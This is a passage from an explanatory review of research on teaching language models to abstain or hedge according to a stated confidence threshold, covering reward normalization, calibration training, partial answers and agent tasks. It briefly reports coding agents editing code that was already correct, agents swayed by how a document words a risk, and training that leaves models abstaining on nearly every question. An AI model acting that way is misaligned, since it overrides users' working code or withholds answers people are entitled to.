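| A program using a separately trained judge | It produces enough correct answers to choose from | The confidence signal and the comparison with *t* |

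A fall in coverage as *t* rises is evidence about the model only in the first row. In Moon's experiment, the program's coverage fell steeply, but the same models' own coverage hardly changed. The program's results show that P(True) contained useful information about errors, but not that the models could use it to follow a threshold.

A bad score can also come from the system. When Moon's program failed on PopQA, the models and their P(True) were the same as in the successful test, and only the source of the grades had changed. The failure showed that the correction did not fit the new questions, but not that P(True) had stopped separating right answers from wrong ones.

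Developers who report results with an outside rule should say so, because users may not have the program that applies it. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano scored −0.004 with the rule and −0.688 when it chose for itself whether to answer. A user who only put the penalty in the prompt would have got the lower score.

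## Does training one kind of calibration produce the other?

The published experiments do not show that training a model to report accurate probabilities also teaches it to follow a stated threshold, or the reverse. In the closest test, training an open model to state its confidence more accurately gave good results when a program applied the threshold to that confidence, but the model scored slightly worse than before when it decided for itself whether to answer. Most other studies trained one skill and tested only that one.

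### One model trained both ways

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on math problems in two ways. In the first, each prompt stated a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the model was rewarded under the penalty scheme. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the trained model abstained about as often at every threshold. It abstained too much even at *t* = 0, where abstaining can't help, and often got fewer questions right than a model trained only to be correct. Training reduced its errors overall, but the ratio of correct to wrong answers did not improve as *t* rose. The researchers suggest that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

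In the second, the model stated a probability with each answer. Its reward was correctness minus the Brier score, which is the threshold reward averaged over all thresholds. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems. Discrimination is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer had higher confidence.

| Source of the confidence | Signal-to-noise gain | Discrimination | Calibration error | Accuracy when answering everything |
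|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, original model | 0.084 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 29% |
| Stated, after ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.101 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Stated, after confidence training | 0.802 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 40% |
| Critic network, ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.202 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 39% |

If the logarithm is natural, a gain of 0.101 means the ratio of correct to wrong answers, taken over all thresholds, was 1.1 times the baseline ratio when the model answered everything. A gain of 0.802 means it was 2.2 times that baseline ratio.

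The paper calls this behavioral calibration, but a program outside the model applied the threshold. The result shows that the model's stated probabilities became much more useful, but it doesn't show that the model itself got better at choosing when to answer or abstain.

The last row is for a critic, a second network that some training methods use to predict the model's reward. This critic had the highest gain of all, although the model it accompanied had learned only to be correct and had no reason to abstain. A high gain can therefore come from a signal that the model itself never outputs.

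The ability to report confidence partly carried over to other subjects. Training only on math raised the model's gain on SimpleQA's factual questions from 0.066 to 0.411 and lowered its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, which is still very high. The model got only 6% of the questions right.

The two training runs are not a fair test of which skill is easier to learn, because Wu, Liu and colleagues used a different training algorithm for each and describe the threshold experiments as preliminary. The failed run used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which may explain much of the failure.

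### How the threshold drops out of the training signal

GRPO samples a group of replies to the same prompt and gives each one a reward. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

He and colleagues show that the division can remove the threshold. Suppose a group contains only two reward values. A fraction *ρ* of the replies earn the higher reward *r*₁, and the rest earn the lower reward *r*₂. The average is *ρr*₁ + (1 − *ρ*)*r*₂, so the higher reward is (1 − *ρ*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂) above it and the lower reward is *ρ*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) below it. The standard deviation is (*r*₁ − *r*₂)√(*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)). Dividing by it cancels the difference between the rewards, and leaves

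advantage of the better replies = √((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*),

advantage of the worse replies = −√(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)).

The threshold affects the reward only through the size of the penalty, and neither formula contains the penalty. For example, suppose a group of eight replies has six abstentions and two wrong answers. An error loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9. After the division, each abstention has an advantage of 0.58 and each error has one of −1.73 at both thresholds. Without the division, each error's advantage would be −0.75 at the lower threshold and −6.75 at the higher one.

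The size matters because a correct answer ranks above an abstention, and an abstention above an error, whatever the threshold. The threshold determines only how many correct answers it takes to make up for one error.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on a question but attempts it in only one of eight replies. It should learn to answer more often at *t* = 0.5 and less often at *t* = 0.9. With the division, the single attempt has an advantage of 2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong. The average is +1.06, so training encourages answering at both thresholds. Without the division, the average is +0.35 at 0.5 and −1.75 at 0.9, so training pushes the model in the right direction at both. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when answers are this rare, the division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. The paper also shows that training with abstention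 as an option can end with a model abstaining on nearly every question.

A group in which every reply earns the same reward has no effect on training, because all the advantages are zero. Only groups that contain all three of correct answers, errors and abstentions keep some information about *t* after the division. When He and colleagues repeated the failed method, such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Increasing the group size from 8 to 16 replies did not make the model respond to the threshold.

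### Keeping the threshold in

The fix from He et al. still subtracts the group's average but drops the division. Without the division, prompts with high thresholds can dominate training and make it unstable, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold *t* approaches 1, reaching 99 at *t* = 0.99.

To limit this, they multiply every reward at a given threshold by (1 − *t*)ᵇ. If the model has a probability *q* of being correct, the expected reward for answering becomes

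(1 − *t*)ᵇ · (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The multiplier is positive, so answering is still worthwhile exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. At *b* = 0 the rewards are the original ones. At *b* = 1 a correct answer earns 1 − *t* and an error loses *t*, so no reward or penalty is larger than 1. He and colleagues raise *b* steadily from 0 to 1 during training so that the signal is strong early and training is stable later.

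The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 on 30,000 questions. Half were math problems, and half came from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of those paragraphs. The prompts stated thresholds between 0 and 0.9.

Across eight benchmarks, raising *t* from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. Raising *t* had almost no effect after training on the same questions with Wu, Liu and colleagues' original method. So a model can learn to use a stated threshold when deciding whether to answer.

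The model did not learn to follow the threshold exactly. At *t* = 0.9, it answered about half the questions with 81% accuracy. That loses nearly half a point per question under the penalty scheme, so declining every question would have scored better. The model did especially badly on SimpleQA Verified, which tests facts it mostly didn't know. Its accuracy there was below the threshold by an average of 0.381 over ten thresholds, compared with 0.389 for a model trained only to be correct.

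Further tests support He and colleagues' diagnosis. When they put the division back into their method and changed nothing else, the model again abstained about equally at different thresholds. With *b* fixed at 0, the model responded to the threshold early in training, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. Fixing *b* at 1 removed this response, even though the rewards still depended on *t*. So keeping the threshold in the training signal is not enough if the signal is too weak. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

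The version with *b* fixed at 1 also shows that a good average score is poor evidence that a model follows thresholds. It scored 0.136, averaged equally over the benchmarks on the scale where a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, compared with 0.153 for the version that did respond to thresholds and 0.072 for the model trained only to be correct. The unresponsive version even had a slightly smaller average shortfall in accuracy than the responsive one (0.109 against 0.114). Most of the improvement over the model trained only to be correct came from abstaining on hard questions at every threshold.

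### Comparison with trained confidence reports

In He and colleagues' comparison of trained choices with an outside rule, trained choices scored higher on average at 30 billion parameters and lower at 4 billion. The models that reported their confidence had learned to do so through Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), a method by Mehul Damani and colleagues that uses the same reward as Wu, Liu and colleagues' confidence training.

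With all the questions pooled, the average shortfall in accuracy was lower for trained choices than for RLCR at both model sizes. It was 0.013 against 0.090 in the smaller models, and 0.001 against 0.025 in the larger ones. But the smaller RLCR model's figure is misleading, because He and colleagues count accuracy as 0 when a model answers nothing. Declining every question at *t* = 0.9 therefore adds 0.9 to the total over ten thresholds, or 0.09 to the average.

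RLCR's shortfall was exactly 0.090 on four benchmarks, including GSM8K, where the model was 93% accurate when it answered every question. The model probably never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more on those benchmarks, so the program withheld every answer. On GSM8K this was too cautious, but the measure counts it as overconfidence. The larger RLCR model had no shortfall on GSM8K, so the advantage of trained choices at that size is more convincing.

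Neither kind of training reduced the models' knowledge much. When the smaller models had to answer every question, they got about 57% of the pooled questions right after either kind of training, compared with 58% after training only for correctness.

This comparison can't show whether the two skills are the same, because He and colleagues tested each model only on the skill it was trained for. They did not put a threshold in the RLCR model's prompt or ask the other model for a probability.

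They did estimate a distribution of confidence from the larger model's choices. For example, if a model's coverage falls from 70% to 62% when *t* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, this method assigns 8% of the questions a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. The resulting distribution had a standard deviation of 0.234, slightly higher than the 0.213 for RLCR's stated confidence. But two models can have identical distributions and be confident about different questions. Comparing a single model's choices and reports on each question would be much more informative.

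### One model or one for each penalty?

Mohamadi and colleagues are more doubtful that one model can adapt to every penalty. They found that 11 frontier models rarely abstained, even when a prompt said that an error would lose 100 points. They concluded that models need to learn during training when to abstain. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty.

Qwen3.5-4B was trained on hard problems from the MATH dataset with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 for wrong answers. Between the lowest and highest penalties, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% of all questions, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 88.6% to 95.8%, and abstention rose from near zero to 34%. The 95.8% accuracy exceeded the 91% threshold implied by a penalty of 10.

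Mohamadi and colleagues then trained one model on all five penalties, with the penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. They take this as a sign that the changing penalties acted partly as noise during training.

According to He and colleagues, Mohamadi and colleagues argue that a model's limited capacity prevents it from doing well at every penalty. The main discussion in the revised text of *Honesty over Accuracy* is more cautious, and describes getting a single model to adapt fully to the penalty as an open optimization problem. He and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the training method. Their 4-billion-parameter model changed its abstention rate by about 30 percentage points, which is strong evidence that a model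 of this size can respond to a wide range of thresholds.

That reply leaves two questions open. Mohamadi et al. trained their logic-puzzle models with a version of GRPO that already omits the division. If they also used it for the model trained with all five penalties, the division can't explain that model's weak response. He et al. also did not compare their model with separate models trained for each threshold, so a single model might respond to every threshold and still do worse at each one than a model trained for it.

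The evidence for training a specialist model for each penalty is mixed. On the logic puzzles, the model trained for a given penalty usually scored best, or nearly best, at that penalty. On MATH, this held exactly for only three of the five penalties, and models trained for neighboring penalties came close at the other two.

### Choices that depended on familiar wording

Moon trained the released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to choose whether to answer or abstain, using example replies to 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The training didn't use reinforcement learning, so the division in GRPO can't explain the results. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the example reply was an answer if the model's recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. When the prompt contained no rule or an instruction never to abstain, the example reply was always an answer.

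Moon also trained one model on examples at four thresholds. The table compares how many test questions each model answered with the coverage of the rule used to create the examples, which applies an external threshold to recalibrated P(True).

| *t* | Trained at 0.5 and 0.9 | Trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | External threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
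| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, when it should have answered more. At 0.75 it declined nearly everything, including about 95% of the questions that the original model got right and for which P(True) was above 75%. Only 3.3% of the training examples at 0.9 contained an answer, so the model may have learned little more than to abstain at high thresholds.

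Training on four thresholds worked much better. Coverage fell steadily as *t* rose, and the share of questions with a reversal dropped from 14.6% to 0.1%. At 0.4 and 0.6, which the model had not seen in training, it also scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, but it did not at 0.75. It still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, which required its choices at each unseen threshold to match the external threshold at that value better than at the neighboring training values. They never did. This test is stricter than asking for sensible choices because it requires the model to reproduce the rule behind its examples. The second model also had 50% more training examples and came from a single run, so the improvement may not be due only to the extra thresholds.

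Neither model kept its pattern of abstentions when the prompt's wording changed. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised coverage at a threshold of 0.75 from 1% to about 94% in the first model and from about 6% to 93% in the second. When Moon expressed the same rule as penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points instead of a threshold, both models answered roughly 40% of the questions at every penalty. They had learned to respond only to a particular form of instruction.

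Moon also checked whether OLMo 3 had learned what it knows or only which questions tend to be hard. It learned to select questions roughly as well from examples based on another model's confidence as from examples based on its own. It may therefore have learned mainly which questions are generally hard.

Qwen2.5-7B did better. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it scored +0.088 at the unseen threshold of 0.75, up from −0.054 before training. Examples based on its own confidence worked better than those based on another model's. Qwen2.5-7B may have done better because 29% of its examples at 0.9 gave an answer, so it had many more examples of when to answer at a high threshold. This result comes from one training run and 500 test questions.

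### Choices after confidence training

Moon separately trained both models to state a confidence equal to their recalibrated P(True), then tested their choices as well as their stated confidence. The table gives scores at *t* = 0.75 under the penalty scheme. A dash means Moon did not report that combination.

| Model | Extra training | Model's own choices | External threshold on stated confidence |
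|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | −0.05 | −0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Confidence | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Choices | +0.09 | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | None | −0.23 | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | Confidence | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Choices | 0.00 | – |

For Qwen2.5, confidence training took the external rule from very poor to better than always abstaining, but it did not improve the model's own choices. The score for those choices fell slightly, which could be chance, since Moon gives no margin of error and trained the model only once. But if reporting a probability and acting on a threshold were a single skill, such a large improvement in the reports should have improved the choices too.

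OLMo 3's choices did improve after confidence training, but probably because it became more cautious in general. In two of three training runs, it learned to state 29% confidence for nearly every answer. This reduced its average overconfidence, but its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In the run with results for its choices, coverage at *t* = 0.75 fell from 30% to 8%, so it scored close to a model that always abstains. It still did not answer more questions at a lower threshold, since its coverage at *t* = 0.6 was 7%.

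Moon did not test whether training a model's choices improved the confidence it stated. The models that He et al. trained could provide a stronger test in both directions without further training. Researchers would only need to give the RLCR model thresholds for answering and ask the threshold-trained model for probabilities, using the same questions for both.

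## Does the idea work for long answers and for users who state no threshold?

The idea can work for long answers if the model leaves out details it is unsure of, but the best results so far come from programs that apply the threshold for the model. Tests with stated thresholds can show whether a model can adjust its caution, but not how cautious it will be when a user states no threshold.

### The most useful reply above the threshold

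Under the 2025 definition by Kalai and colleagues, a model should give the most useful reply whose chance of being right is above the threshold, and that reply can be a partial answer. Suppose a model's best guess at someone's birthday is 12 October. It gives that date a 35% chance, October a 60% chance and autumn a 92% chance.

| Stated threshold | Replies that reach it | Most useful of these |
|---|---|---|
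| 0.25 | Date, month, season | "12 October" |
| 0.5 | Month, season | "In October" |
| 0.75 | Season | "In autumn" |
| 0.9 | Season | "In autumn" |
| 0.95 | None | "I don't know" |

A model that could only give the full date or abstain would have to abstain in the last four rows.

The usual grades of correct, wrong and abstained can't reward the partial answers. SimpleQA's grading instructions, which Wu, Liu and colleagues reprint, treat a vague reply as "not attempted" if it doesn't contradict the reference answer. "In autumn" would therefore earn 0 if true and lose the full penalty if false. At *t* = 0.75 it would lose 0.24 points on average, so the model would do better to say "I don't know". But if any true reply earned full credit, the model could always earn 1 point by answering "on some day of the year".

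Graders therefore need to measure how useful an answer is. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) measures how far a reply narrows the possibilities. If a full date scores 1 on such a scale, naming the month scores log 12/log 365, or 0.42, and naming the season scores log 4/log 365, or 0.23.

Multiplying the reward for a correct answer by its usefulness does not ensure that the reply the definition recommends scores highest. At *t* = 0.5, where an error loses 1 point, the definition recommends "in October", but that reply would average 0.42 × 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.15 points.

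Scoring each level of detail separately solves this. "12 October" implies that the birthday is in autumn, in October and on that exact date. These claims can earn 0.23, 0.19 and 0.58 points if true, and lose *L* times as much if false. Adding a claim raises the expected score exactly when its probability is above *t*, by the same break-even calculation as for a whole answer. The model should therefore keep adding detail until the next claim's probability is below the threshold, as the definition requires.

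Ellinger and Groh use a simpler score, in which any wrong answer loses 1 point. They asked four open models, with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters, for the dates and places of famous people's births and deaths. Asking for the most detailed reliable answer changed the models' average scores on dates by at most 0.10. Yet the models' answers were often partly right. When the researchers cut Ministral 3B's dates down to the year, its accuracy rose from 38% to 75%.

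They then trained each model to give only the detail that at least 16 of its 20 sampled answers agreed on. This raised every model's score on dates, by 0.18 to 0.77, but for the largest model, cutting every date to the year worked even better. The required agreement was always 80%, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can vary its detail with a stated threshold.

### Long answers as collections of claims

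If one falsehood makes a whole answer wrong, the threshold rule is far too strict for long answers. A biography with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has only a 36% chance of containing no errors. At *t* = 0.5, the model should therefore withhold the whole biography, although on average 19 of its claims are true. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting the errors in such an answer would be natural.

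*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the threshold to each claim instead. The model splits its answer into short claims and states its confidence in each one. For any claim below the threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. A program then keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if no version is above it. The model turns what remains back into prose. This closely follows the 2025 definition, except that a program, rather than the model, decides what to keep.

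They measure a claim's information by how few entries in the Wikidata database fit it. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, because more people were born in England than in London. Across five models, making uncertain claims vaguer gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than deleting them. The area under the risk–coverage curve, with coverage measured as information retained, fell by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on a wider range of topics.

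Goren and colleagues also tried putting the threshold in the prompt, both when the model wrote its answer and when it revised one. Neither version produced a meaningful trade-off between errors and information as the threshold changed. The models could supply confidence values that were useful to a program, but they did not use the threshold well themselves, much like the small models that answered short questions.

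### Flagging uncertain steps

Removing a doubtful step from a mathematical solution can make the later steps impossible to follow, so Wu, Liu and colleagues kept every step and highlighted those with a stated confidence below *t*. Their model reasons privately, then writes a solution with a confidence for each step.

They had grades only for the final answers, so they had to combine the step confidences into a single number for training. They tried the product and the minimum. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps, each with a stated confidence of 80%. The product is 11%, a reasonable confidence for a wrong answer, so training does little to correct the ten inflated values. The minimum is 80%, so training pushes the model to lower its confidence in at least one step, ideally the faulty one.

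Taking the minimum can also distort the confidence given to individual steps. If ten steps each have an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole solution has about a 35% chance. For the minimum to be 35%, the model has to give at least one step a confidence of 35%, although each step is 90% likely to be right.

The researchers tested the models on BeyondAIME and used GPT-5 to judge each step.

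| Model | Steps judged correct | Signal-to-noise gain | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 0.019 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 56% | 0.027 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with the product | 50% | 0.183 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with the minimum | 54% | 0.301 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

The model trained with the minimum had a much higher gain than Gemini, but Gemini had the lower calibration error. To see how both can be true, consider how the gain adds up over thresholds. A step with confidence *p* stays unflagged at every threshold up to *p*, so it contributes *p* to the total. The gain therefore simplifies to

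log (average confidence in correct steps / average confidence in wrong steps).

With natural logarithms, Gemini's average confidence was only about 1.02 times as high for correct steps as for wrong ones. For the small model the ratio was 1.35.

Suppose one model gets 89% of its steps right, and states 99% confidence in those and 97% in the rest. Its average confidence is about 10 percentage points too high, and its gain is 0.02. A second model gets 54% right, and states 85% confidence in those and 63% in the rest. Its average confidence is 21 points too high, but its gain is 0.30. The first model has the smaller calibration error because it gets most steps right, so near-certainty is close to its actual accuracy. But a threshold of *t* = 0.75 would flag none of the first model's steps, while it would flag all of the second model's wrong steps and none of its right ones.

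The real models did not separate right steps from wrong ones this cleanly. Gemini's discrimination of 0.72 was not far below the small model's 0.79, so its stated confidence contained more information than its gain suggests. Recalibration might make some of that information usable.

### Stopping partway through

Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried to get step confidences from the critic, the second network that predicts the reward during training. Its estimate fell when the model noticed a contradiction, not at the earlier step that contained the mistake. The critic estimates the chance that the final answer will be right given the solution so far. That chance can be low even if every step is correct, because the model may be making no progress, and it can be high after a mistake that the model is likely to fix.

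The critic is therefore poor at identifying which step is wrong, but the chance of eventual success is the right quantity for deciding whether to continue. *Knowing When to Quit*, by Hen Davidov and colleagues, uses it to stop a model mid-reasoning. A small network reads the model's internal state after each token and estimates the chance of a correct final answer. The method stops the model if the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining, which plays the role of *t*.

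Stopping early saves computation but can lower the score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 0.5, and the chance of success has fallen to 40%. Stopping earns 0.5, while finishing and always giving the answer earns 0.4 on average. But a model that could tell at the end whether its answer was right could give the correct answers and abstain on the rest, for an average of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule does at least as well as checking once at a fixed later point if a solution that falls below the threshold cannot recover before that point.

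The method was tested on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model got 16% right when it answered everything. When the program stopped it on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

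The researchers chose the cut-offs to produce particular abstention rates, so the results don't show whether the method meets a given confidence threshold. Phi-3's answers would still lose points at *t* = 0.75, for example. The program also made all the decisions, and the model never saw a threshold.

### Coding and agent tasks

Kalai and colleagues suggest adding stated thresholds to SWE-bench, a benchmark that runs tests on models' fixes for real software problems. No published study seems to have done this yet. The closest work on code either uses thresholds outside the model or tests a different kind of restraint.

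*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) withholds a finished revision if its confidence is below a threshold. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four coding agents received code in which the bug was already fixed. All four edited the correct code in more than half of their 50 runs. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) builds a similar test from 200 SWE-bench problems. In both tests, the correct solution is to leave the code alone, so an agent that recognizes this should make no edit, whatever the threshold. That decision is different from withholding a fix because the agent doubts it.

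Agents can also respond to a higher threshold by doing more work. An agent that is 70% sure of its fix at *t* = 0.9 could run more tests, become 95% sure and submit it. Its coverage might then stay level as the threshold rises, even if it follows the rule perfectly. Evaluators running a threshold test would therefore need to record how much work the agent did at each threshold as well as whether it submitted a fix.

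### Users who state no threshold

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede this in the *Nature* article and say that questions without a stated scoring rule are closer to real use. But they argue that without a rule, graders have no clear basis for deciding how much an error should count.

Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines the rest. If errors carry no penalty, the first scores higher, 60 points to 45. If each error loses a point, the second scores higher, 40 points to 20. The order changes at a penalty of 3/7, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.3. If the prompt doesn't state a threshold, which model ranks higher depends on a penalty that the graders chose and the models weren't given. With a stated threshold, a single model could be best at every setting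 by changing when it answers.

This is a good argument for fair scoring, but it doesn't make the test a good predictor of ordinary use. The test can show that a model can adjust when told to. That ability matters even if users never mention a threshold, because a company can put one in the system message, the standing instructions it gives the model. But the test doesn't show what threshold the model uses when none is stated. GPT-5-mini, for instance, declined most SimpleQA questions by default but almost none when told to guess.

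The test also doesn't show whether a model can judge the stakes for itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than making up an elevator's capacity limit. A model could follow every stated threshold and still answer both questions at 40% confidence when the user states none. Researchers could test for this by asking similar questions in low-stakes and high-stakes settings, with no threshold, and checking whether the model's cut-off moves, though they would still have to decide how much it should move.

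The wording of a conversation or document can also affect abstention. In one set of tests in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier message from the assistant lowered a Gemma model's abstention rate by 32 percentage points. An insistent user raised the abstention rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss by 41 points, though this may be partly because the user asked it to confirm a claim that the evidence didn't support. In seven cases in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), one agent always held back when a document worded a risk as a warning, but never when the document described the same risk as plain fact. A test that always uses the same instruction would miss effects like these.

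### Hedged replies

A model can also answer with a hedge, such as "I would guess 3 July". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three grades don't handle this. Under SimpleQA's grading instructions, a hedged answer gets the same score as an unhedged one. At *t* = 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right should say "I don't know", even if the user would rather have a guess they could check.

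Graders could give hedged answers smaller rewards and penalties. Suppose that at *t* = 0.75 a plain answer still earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, while a hedged one earns or loses 0.5. Hedging then beats abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%, and a plain answer beats hedging when it is above 83%. The model now has two thresholds instead of one, and it should hedge when its confidence falls between them. The right range for hedging depends on how much a hedged answer helps the user and how much harm a wrong one does.

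A hedge may also leave the reader unsure which part of an answer is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh give the example of "probably March 10, 1879", which doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain. "In March 1879, probably on the 10th" is clearer, and graders could score the month and the day separately.
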